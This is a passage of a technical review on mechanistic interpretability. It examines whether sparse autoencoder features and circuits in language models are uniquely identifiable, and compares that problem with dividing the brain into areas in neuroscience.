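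The two teams disagree about which latents are the basic ones. Leask and colleagues break down the latents of a large SAE into parts that resemble the latents of a small one. Peng and colleagues instead describe one latent in a small SAE as a mixture of mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, each of which has its own latent in the largest SAE. Both breakdowns can be accurate, because two related sets of directions can often be written in terms of each other. So breaking a latent into parts doesn't show that the parts are more basic.

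Peng and colleagues' results are good evidence that SAEs find a common core of features, but much weaker evidence that the largest SAE has found every feature. About 3,000 latents from the 4,096-latent SAE persist, equal to roughly 2 per cent of the largest dictionary, so this test leaves most of that dictionary unexamined. Peng and colleagues have also not yet tested the theory on the residual stream of a model that writes text.

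They also answer the evidence from curved features by pointing out that a few ordinary features can trace a curve if their activations rise and fall together. Small sets of latents did reproduce the curves for dates and colours. If so, the same points can be described as either one curved feature or several straight ones, and we can't tell from the shape alone which description is right.

### Using a dictionary that is not unique

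SAE latents may still be useful even if no SAE finds the one true set of features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating them as a practical way to divide up the activations. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task, because the best size varied between datasets in their tests, which included judging the sentiment of product reviews.

How much uniqueness matters depends on the task. Someone who wants to detect a topic needs only one latent that responds to it reliably, whether or not another SAE would have the same one. But some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model to check, for instance, that it will never lie. Finding no worrying latent in one SAE is weak evidence for that, since an SAE trained with another seed might have had one.

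Besides transcoders, alternatives to the standard SAE include crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or models, and end-to-end training, which also takes the network's output into account (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026). It is hard to say which methods work best. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) and found that differences in design, aims and experimental settings make it difficult to judge how effective SAEs are.

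Bhalla and colleagues propose using groups of latents as units. Their program searches for latents that are active together more or less often than expected from how often each is active. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered the groups for temperature and colour and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider this a workaround because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct. They would prefer a method that learns curved features directly.

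## Is there one correct circuit for a behaviour?

After choosing neurons, attention heads or learned features as their units, researchers still have to find out which units work together to produce a behaviour. A circuit is a proposed set of such units. Researchers have found circuits that reproduce a behaviour well, but how closely a circuit matches the behaviour depends on the test, and very different circuits can pass the same test.

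### How researchers find a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers represent the network as a graph. The nodes are parts of the network, such as attention heads, and an edge joins two nodes if one reads what the other wrote to the residual stream. They then choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that call for it, and a score for how well the model performs it. They ablate each node or edge in turn, measure how much the score changes, and keep the ones that matter. Finally, they ablate everything outside this subset and check whether what remains still produces the behaviour.

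Ablating a part means replacing its activity with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the part's average activity over a set of inputs, and resample ablation, also called patching, uses its activity from a run on a different input. Researchers first searched for circuits by hand. Programs now do most of the searching, by removing edges one at a time, estimating every edge's effect from gradients, or training an on-off switch for each edge.

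### The indirect-object circuit

The classic example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and the sentence continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The score was the model's output for the correct name minus its output for the other name, before the model converts these outputs into probabilities. The score averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher output 99.3 per cent of the time.

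The researchers worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced only what it sent directly to a chosen later part of the model with activity from a sentence containing three unrelated names. They first found heads that copy a name to the output, then heads that steer these "name movers" away from the repeated name, and then heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. When the researchers replaced all the other heads' activity with averages from the three-name sentences, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the original difference. They left the model neurons in place, so the circuit explains only the attention heads' contribution.

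The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

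The circuit did badly on a stricter test of whether it was complete. If it were, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model would affect both equally. Removing all the name movers from the model reduced the difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but a targeted search still found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's difference and the model's as much as 3.09 apart.

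### How the test changes the answer

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested this circuit with different ablation methods. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised its score substantially. In one version the median was well above 100 per cent, which means the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that testing only the selected edges of other circuits, instead of keeping every outgoing edge of the selected parts, had the opposite effect and lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Researchers therefore can't correct for the choice between testing edges and testing whole parts by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

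A circuit's score even depends on whether we average across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the differences first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50 and 200, which average 125. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages instead.

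Some of these choices affect which circuit is correct, as well as how well a circuit scores. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its workings were known. One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Three circuit-finding methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit because they used resampling, or an approximation to it, while the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. When the same type of ablation was used for both, all three methods could recover the circuit perfectly.

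The same thing can happen in a language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons in a small model that was answering two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons changed almost nothing. But giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions also changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly constant across questions. The answer depends on their steady signal, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital.

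### Checking every circuit in a small network

GPT-2's parts form too many subsets for anyone to test them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They tried the two strategies researchers normally use. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. In the XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. To interpret each circuit, they looked for logical operations, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activity of its neurons. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations, which makes more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

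The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry out its steps. XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two algorithms give the same answers through different intermediate steps. Researchers test a match by swapping the activity of the relevant parts between two inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches. In a network trained on images of handwritten digits, they counted 3,209 circuits.

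The totals may exaggerate the disagreement. A neuron that is active only when both inputs are 1 computes AND if high activity stands for 1, and the reverse of AND if high activity stands for 0. Interpretations that differ only in this way are equivalent. Some of the 85 circuits may also contain others, because adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit gives another working circuit. But relabelling high and low activity cannot explain why different sets of neurons work.

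An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the chosen criteria single it out. XOR has only four possible inputs, and the researchers could read every activation and test every circuit, so more data or a better search would not have helped. The criteria were too weak to select one explanation.

### Do language models have many circuits too?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits for the same behaviour in GPT-2. They trained a switch for every edge to find a subset of edges that completes the sentences about Mary and John, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. Two of the resulting subsets, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each preferred the correct name every time, even with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 expected for two random subsets of these sizes. The researchers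 also found a circuit with three edges, and found good replacements after banning any one of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist while the model runs normally. Their experiment shows that GPT-2 contains several subsets of edges that can do the task alone, but it is weaker evidence that the intact model uses them all. When they removed the smaller circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about the same as guessing, even though at least 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the network, unless switched off, interferes with the larger circuit.

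Searches that aren't designed to find different circuits give a less extreme result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, found in five models with tokens of varying frequency. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found only for one frequency range also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most ranges gave at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with tokens from the same range also produced different circuits. The method can detect real specialisation, since it found a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. In the copying circuits, much of the variety seems to arise because the search selects among interchangeable edges.

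Yavuz found that separate sets of neurons could produce the same change in a model's answer. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the question about the hero often made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer had a small lead, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had a larger one. A small effect is enough to overturn a small lead, so separate subsets can each change the answer without being duplicate mechanisms.

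A single behaviour may also involve several mechanisms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that different wordings of a task tend to activate different circuits, much as some brain parcels shift when a person changes task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) therefore groups examples that the model seems to process similarly, then looks for a circuit for each group.

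The answer also depends on the size of the units. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components recur across examples of a task, but mostly the same components appear in circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of neurons differ between tasks, but they also vary between examples of the same task.

### Does a circuit have to be unique?

One reply is to use a stricter criterion for circuits. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer, and either is enough. Each route alone reproduces the behaviour, but only the two together pass Wang and colleagues' completeness test, because removing one from the model leaves the other working. The stricter criterion therefore counts the two rival circuits as one larger circuit. But the test covers every subset of the circuit, and even 26 heads have 67 million subsets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness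 in Language Models* (2025) describes a faster check, in which researchers remove the whole circuit and see whether the model can still do the task. Chen and colleagues' rival circuits both passed this check, so passing it does not guarantee that a circuit is unique.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces tests on samples with proofs that a circuit works for every input, and every replacement activity, within a given range. Such proofs rule out circuits that succeed only on the examples tested, but more than one circuit may still work across the whole range.

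Researchers can also require an explanation to match a circuit's internal steps as well as its output. This would rule out an algorithm that gives the right answers through steps the network doesn't take. But the 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found had already passed such a test. Méloux and colleagues suggest combining complementary criteria, which should narrow the choice further, though more than one explanation could still meet them all.

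Others deny that uniqueness is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes constructive empiricism, a position in the philosophy of science on which people can accept a theory because it predicts what they observe, without believing that it describes the hidden mechanism. This is reasonable for controlling a behaviour on familiar inputs, but riskier for predicting what a model will do in a new situation, since two circuits that match on every tested input may differ on the next one. If they do differ, researchers can use the new input to choose between them.

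Several explanations are also often valid because they answer different questions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and what they want to use it for. That can settle a dispute between someone who needs a rough intervention and someone who needs a guarantee, but not the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the goal and the level of detail the same.

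### Tracing circuits through learned features

Circuit tracing uses learned features, rather than attention heads or neurons, as the nodes of a circuit. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to imitate the output of the neurons in that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the neurons gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

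To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model by holding the attention weights at their values from the original run and adding an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. If a layer's neurons output (2.5, 0.8) and the features give (2, 1), the error term is (0.5, −0.2). The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because a model with bad features would match just as well once larger error terms were added.

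The researchers then draw a graph of how the features affect one another. The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection to t on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Error terms appear as nodes that affect other nodes but have no inputs, so the trail stops there. In one representative graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output led back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. When someone asked a model for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why it refused.

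Fixing the attention weights hides another part of the computation. If "Aunt Sally" appears early in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is what an induction head explains.

The nodes come from a learned dictionary, so the doubts about whether SAEs find a network's true features also apply to the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that a model completed with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. They group related features by hand to make the graphs readable. The design of the transcoder also changes the circuit. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

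The shorter path is easier to read but may be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model with a known mechanism, a cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a many-step circuit as a sum of single steps, and that the usual penalties for using too many features can encourage this. Researchers therefore have to test a graph by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse after many layers.

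### Dividing the weights instead

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which trains the components with three aims. The components must add up to the network's original weights (faithfulness), the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality), and each should involve as few layers and directions as possible (simplicity).

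A small example shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Take a weight matrix that copies two numbers unchanged. It can be divided in at least two ways:

| Division | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| By coordinate | (x, y) → (x, 0) | (x, y) → (0, y) |
| By sum and difference | (x, y) → ((x+y)/2, (x+y)/2) | (x, y) → ((x−y)/2, (y−x)/2) |

Both pairs add up to the original matrix, and all four components are equally simple. If the network only receives inputs such as (3, 0) and (0, 2), the division by coordinate needs one component at a time and the other needs both, so the first is more minimal. If x and y are usually both present and unrelated, both divisions need two components and meet the three aims equally well.

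In toy models with known mechanisms, parameter decomposition has recovered the right components even when the features were in superposition or the mechanism was spread over several parts. It also found induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation required by using subcomponents that each belong to one weight matrix, read from one direction and write to one direction. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents are necessary for each input. Training then switches the others off to random degrees and penalises any change in the output.

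Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for the combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. Under ordinary ablation, two subcomponents that push the output equally hard in opposite directions can both look unnecessary, because removing them together changes nothing. Removing only one does change the output, so the new method has to count both as necessary.

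They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, with an average of 205 at each position in a text. Many had clear roles. Most of the subcomponents that control attention spanned several heads. One helped several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing it greatly reduced that attention. They also edited the model's predictions about emotions by changing subcomponents by hand.

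The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in regular use. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly every feature they had. The steady count is encouraging, but each run could still have found different subcomponents.

The reconstruction is still poor. With the unnecessary subcomponents wholly or partly switched off, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 8 to 27 per cent of its training, depending on how the researchers switched them off. The decomposition withstood a short search for damaging combinations fairly well, but a search eight times as long found combinations that destroyed the model's predictions, so some of the subcomponents classed as unnecessary still mattered together. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete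 resistance to such searches would be desirable, and they are not confident that they chose the best penalties. They consider components that met all their aims strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

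## Is the problem the same in brains and in neural networks?

Neuroscientists have found several ways to divide a brain into units, and interpretability researchers have found several ways to divide a neural network. In both fields, the resulting divisions often disagree. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists finding a suitable unit of analysis among the challenges of explaining large AI systems, and notes that neuroscientists know such challenges well. The problems are similar, but researchers have different evidence to work with. They can measure and change a network far more precisely than a brain, but a network lacks some of the clues that anatomists use to find borders between brain areas.

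### Three criteria in two systems

Each of the main criteria for brain maps has a rough counterpart in a network.

| Brain | Network | What matches | What does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell structure | Architecture and weights | Both describe the parts without their activity | Developers set the borders of neurons and heads, while anatomists have to find the borders of areas |
| Function | What activates a part | Results depend on the chosen tasks or texts | Activations are exact, while an fMRI signal is an indirect measure of many thousands of nerve cells |
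| Connections | The influence of one part on another | Researchers can compare wiring with correlated activity | An attention head can read from every earlier layer, so no pathway between layers is missing |

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the last pairing. They treat attention heads as cortical regions, the residual stream as the nerve fibres between them, and a run of the model on varied text as a resting scan. They stress that they are borrowing methods and do not claim that transformers work like brains. They do not propose the other two pairings.

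The match is weakest for cell structure. In the cortex, stained sections show cell structure and tracer injections show connections. These are different kinds of evidence, so a border that appears in both is more credible. In a neural network, the weights are the connections, and they are also the only thing that distinguishes model neurons in the same layer. Agreement between a division by structure and a division by connections is therefore weaker evidence in a network, because both come from the same weights.

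### What makes networks easier to divide

An interpretability researcher can read every weight and activation, so disagreements cannot come from a poor recording of the network. The researcher can also intervene exactly, by changing a single number, running the same text again, and then undoing the change. Causal evidence is hard to obtain in people, because researchers have to rely on brain damage or coarse magnetic stimulation (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*).

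Researchers can also retrain a network from a new random start, which is a little like growing the same brain twice. Gurnee and colleagues used this to find neurons that recur across networks. If researchers instead train two SAEs on the same network and the SAEs learn different latents, the difference must come from the method, because the network has not changed.

Finally, researchers can build small networks whose workings they already know, and check whether a method recovers them. Neuroscientists can't do this with human cortex, because no piece of it is fully understood. But these advantages don't settle what counts as a unit. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues could test everything and still found many circuits that worked perfectly.

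### What networks lack

Many methods find cortical borders by comparing each piece of cortex with its neighbours, but model neurons have no neighbours. Their order within a layer is arbitrary. If a programmer swaps neuron 5 with neuron 900 and moves their weights with them, the network gives exactly the same output, so a border between neurons 5 and 6 would mean nothing. The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary too, so only the order of the layers matters.

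In a network that uses ReLU, even the size of a neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. If a programmer multiplies vᵢ and bᵢ, the weights that set neuron i's activation aᵢ, by a positive number c and divides its output vector wᵢ by c, the neuron adds the same amount to the residual stream as before:

(c aᵢ)(wᵢ / c) = aᵢwᵢ

A neuron's activation can be made larger without changing its effect, so a larger activation doesn't show that one neuron matters more than another. When researchers can rotate the residual stream without changing the output, its individual coordinates carry no information about how the network works.

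Anatomists can also use differences between kinds of cell. Area 4, for example, contains giant Betz cells. But the model neurons in a layer all follow the same formula. A researcher can sort them into types by their weights or activity, but these types would not independently support a division based on the same weights or activity.

Development and evolution provide further evidence about brains. The border between areas 3 and 4 is more credible because Brodmann found it in rabbits and wallabies as well as in humans. Researchers can save a network's training history step by step, but a part can change its role during training, as some induction heads do. Similar models may also share features because of a common origin. *FNF* (2026) reports that each family of language models has distinctive patterns of activity. These patterns can help identify a model's origin, but they give no reason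 to expect the same units in unrelated models.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether researchers with perfect data about a system would discover its units. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which engineers understand completely. Its working units include registers, which hold numbers, and adders, which sum them, and each consists of many transistors. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games, and used standard neuroscience methods to look for this organisation.

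They began by removing one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were each necessary for only one or two of the games. It would be wrong to call some of these "Donkey Kong transistors", because they help with general operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game.

Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of the whole chip to six underlying signals. Some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the chip's operation, but finding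 them did not explain how it processes information.

The researchers lacked the right units and experiments that could reveal them. More recordings of the same games would not have solved the problem, since they already had the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one operation, such as a single sum, instead of running a game. They also think the right structure would be fairly easy to test once someone proposed it.

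The experiment covered only the start of three games, and Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive. They also accept that a chip designed by a small team differs greatly from a brain. A language model is closer to the chip in that researchers have complete access to it. But engineers can tell when a method has missed the chip's registers and adders, because they chose those parts before they built it. Researchers can't check a method this way on a language model, because nobody chose the mechanisms it learns.

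### Localizers for language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested language models with an adapted version of the functional localizer that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language regions. They ran 18 models on 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each 12 words long, and recorded the activity after each layer. For each coordinate, they calculated a t-value, which is the difference between the average responses to sentences and to strings of made-up words, divided by the uncertainty of that difference. They then chose the 1 per cent of coordinates with the highest t-values.

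They then set the chosen coordinates to zero in ten models. Several produced nonsense rather than finishing "The quick brown fox", but usually completed it when the researchers zeroed the same number of random coordinates instead. Zeroing 0.125 per cent of the coordinates lowered scores on three language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random ones.

Results for other abilities were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised coordinates for demanding reasoning in three of ten models, and for theory of mind (reasoning about other people's beliefs) in four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Removing the chosen coordinates did no more harm than removing random ones. Removing coordinates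 chosen with a maths localizer even impaired theory of mind more than removing those chosen for theory of mind.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports more positive results. In 20 models, ablating the theory-of-mind network generally also impaired pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. AlKhamissi, Jamaa and their colleagues used only ten stories about false beliefs and ten comparison stories, so chance could have affected which coordinates they chose.

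The language result shows that the chosen coordinates matter, but not that they form a separate language system. People with damage to the brain's language regions can often still do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their damaged models could not do any task posed in words.

Another problem is that these coordinates belong to the residual stream. If someone rotated the stream without changing the model's behaviour, the localizer would select different directions. The stream is also a running sum, so setting a coordinate to zero after layer 20 erases everything the first 20 layers added to it. We can therefore learn little from the damage about where the model does the computation.

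Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localizer selected outliers, coordinates whose values can be 20 times larger than others and whose removal does great damage. Size alone should not produce a high t-value, because multiplying a coordinate's values by 20 also multiplies their variation by 20. But if an outlier responded slightly but reliably more to sentences, the localizer could select it, and removing it could account for much of the harm.

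Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, provide some evidence against this explanation. They compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 points of grammar in seven models. For each point, they split the sentences into two halves and ran the localizer on each. The two sets of coordinates overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent on average. When they instead used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled them "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap was only about 1 per cent. If the localizer simply selected outliers, it should have chosen the same ones even with random labels. Removing the chosen coordinates lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 20.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The average drop was 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random coordinates.

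The study found no general grammar coordinates, since no coordinate was in the top 1 per cent for all 67 points of grammar. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between determiner and noun, shared 15 to 23 per cent of their coordinates with each other but only 6 to 8 per cent with other points of grammar. Some phenomena that linguists group together, such as those involving quantifiers, shared very few coordinates. As with brain regions, the researcher's categories may not match how the system is organised.

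### Networks and communities of activity

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses independent component analysis, a common method for finding networks in fMRI data. The method separates a mixed signal into sources that are as statistically independent as possible. Here, each source gives a set of coordinates that tend to be active together, and one coordinate can belong to several sets.

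Liu and colleagues analysed what the neuron layers of three models wrote to the residual stream. They extracted ten template networks from one sample of texts and looked for similar networks in new texts. They counted two networks as similar if the coordinates they shared made up more than 20 per cent of all the coordinates in either. Two networks of 30 coordinates each would count as similar if they shared 11. Even by this lenient standard, their counts for four kinds of text add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten templates are too few. That would make the mismatch a difference of scale, but the counts would also be low if the larger models had no stable networks of this kind.

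Removing all ten networks from GPT-2 lowered its accuracy at classifying news stories from 86 to 56 per cent, although they made up less than 2 per cent of the coordinates. Removing a random 15 per cent of the coordinates left accuracy at 85 per cent. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing ten networks reduced accuracy on the same task to zero. Random guessing would have done better, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The networks were important, but the experiment doesn't show that each had its own function.

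Li and colleagues instead grouped the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the size of each head's output at every token in about 49,000 tokens of text and correlated the heads, after removing the effect of the overall size of the residual stream. Rotating the stream does not change the size of a head's output, so this method avoids the problem with individual coordinates. A program then looked for communities, groups of heads that are more strongly correlated than expected, by maximising

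Q = (1/2m) Σ (Wᵢⱼ − γkᵢkⱼ/2m)

The sum covers pairs of heads in the same community. Wᵢⱼ is the correlation between heads i and j, with negative values set to zero; kᵢ is the total of head i's correlations; and 2m is the total for all heads. A larger γ favours more and smaller communities.

The model's heads share some weights in groups of four, which allows a partial check of the communities. On average, 79.5 per cent of each group fell into the same community, compared with 68.5 per cent after random shuffling. The communities therefore reflect the architecture to some extent, but this test is easy to pass. Li and colleagues tried 16 values of γ and kept the map with the highest Q. Raising γ lowers Q for any given map, so their rule favours the smallest γ and a coarse map. If a map split each layer's heads into two equal halves, a random group of four would have, on average, about 68 per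 cent of its heads in the same half.

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for communities that match mental abilities. They linked skills to the tests that require them, and tests to the parts of Llama-type models that contribute to performance. The resulting groups of skills did not match standard categories such as memory and language. Retraining only the parts linked to a particular set of skills changed the weights more than retraining random parts, but accuracy was not clearly better, and retraining every part worked best.

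These results don't support dividing the models into parts for memory, language and so on. But the links between skills and parts depend on the choice of tests. If two skills always appear in the same tests, the method will link them to the same parts, whatever the model does internally.

### Do the methods find the same units?

The units often don't coincide, even when researchers compare circuits found by a single method. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concerned its use, such as keeping track of objects or naming a capital city. In the human brain, much research suggests that one network handles many aspects of language form but not reasoning or knowledge of the world.

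The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of edges two circuits shared by the number in at least one of them. The median was 0.15 between two tasks about form and 0.11 between a task about form and one about use. This small difference is weak evidence for a common language region. The researchers also tested how well each circuit could do the other tasks, on a scale where 0 means no recovery of the model's performance and 1 means full recovery. The medians were 0.11 between tasks about form and 0.14 between tasks about use, but only 0.01 and 0.05 across the two groups. A clustering program separated the form tasks from the others when it used these scores, but not when it used overlap.

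The same circuits can therefore support different groupings. Hanna and colleagues favour testing circuits on other tasks because this gives more weight to the edges that matter most. Their results were similar whether they built circuits from larger components or single coordinates, so the choice of units does not explain the contrast.

Some methods do agree. Li and colleagues report that their communities of heads also recover known circuits. But it is harder to compare the language localizer, which selects coordinates, with Hanna and colleagues' main circuits, which are sets of edges. Neuroscientists can at least place most brain maps on the same cortical surface.

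### Which disagreements arise in networks?

Neurons and heads do not compete, because they are separate parts of the same architecture. A layer contains many of both, so choosing between layers and their parts is a matter of scale. Choosing between these ready-made parts and learned features is harder. Merging whole neurons cannot produce features that share neurons, even with more data. Researchers also have no general standard for choosing between a division set by the architecture and one learned because it gives a sparse reconstruction. Neurons and features are therefore incommensurable in the same way that cortical areas and chains of patches may be. Learned attention units that combine several heads create the same problem.

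The conflict is milder in neural networks than in the brain, because researchers know exactly how each feature's direction combines the coordinates. A specific goal can also provide a standard for choosing units, as when Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could make a verb agree with its subject.

Different SAEs can also learn different features from the same network. Feature splitting can be purely a difference of scale. The mismatch between SAEs trained with different seeds is partly error, since longer training reduces it. But some of it may remain even with perfect training, because several sets of latents can fit a curved feature equally well.

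Circuits can disagree for that reason too. The rival circuits in the XOR network all meet the same criterion, which is too weak to single one out, so they are not incommensurable. The same could be true of brain maps, but it is much harder to detect in them, because a rival map could always be a product of noisy data or differences between people.

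## How can a division be tested when no correct answer is known?

Neuroscientists have no universally accepted map of the cortex to score a new map against, and interpretability researchers have no list of a language model's true features. Both groups therefore rely on four indirect tests. They check whether a division recurs in new data, whether its units are uniform inside, whether it predicts something that wasn't used to make it, and whether it beats a random division. A bad division can pass any one of these tests.

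*Human Brain Mapping* (Arslan, Ktena and colleagues, 2017) applied all four tests to brain maps. It compared 10 methods that map each person separately and 24 that produce one map for a group, using resting scans from two sets of 100 people. Two of the individual methods ignored brain activity. The random method placed parcel centres randomly on the cortex, at least a set distance apart, and the geometric method grouped places only by their coordinates. Any method that uses the scans should do better than these two.

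### Does the division recur?

Arslan and colleagues used each method to make two maps per person, from half-hour sets of scans recorded on different days, and measured how well the maps overlapped. The geometric maps were among the most reproducible, as expected, because they depend on the coordinates of a person's cortex, which don't change from one day to the next. The other top performer was a connectivity method that favours parcels of even size. K-means, a common clustering program, fitted the scans best but gave much less reproducible maps.

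A method can produce the same map again and again because of its own biases, and would do so even in a cortex with no borders. Similarly, SAEs could all learn the same compound of two features because the training penalty favours it. Repeating the analysis with a different method is a stricter test than repeating it with new data, provided the two methods have different biases. A border that fails to reproduce may still be real, because noisy scans can hide it.

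### Are the units uniform inside?

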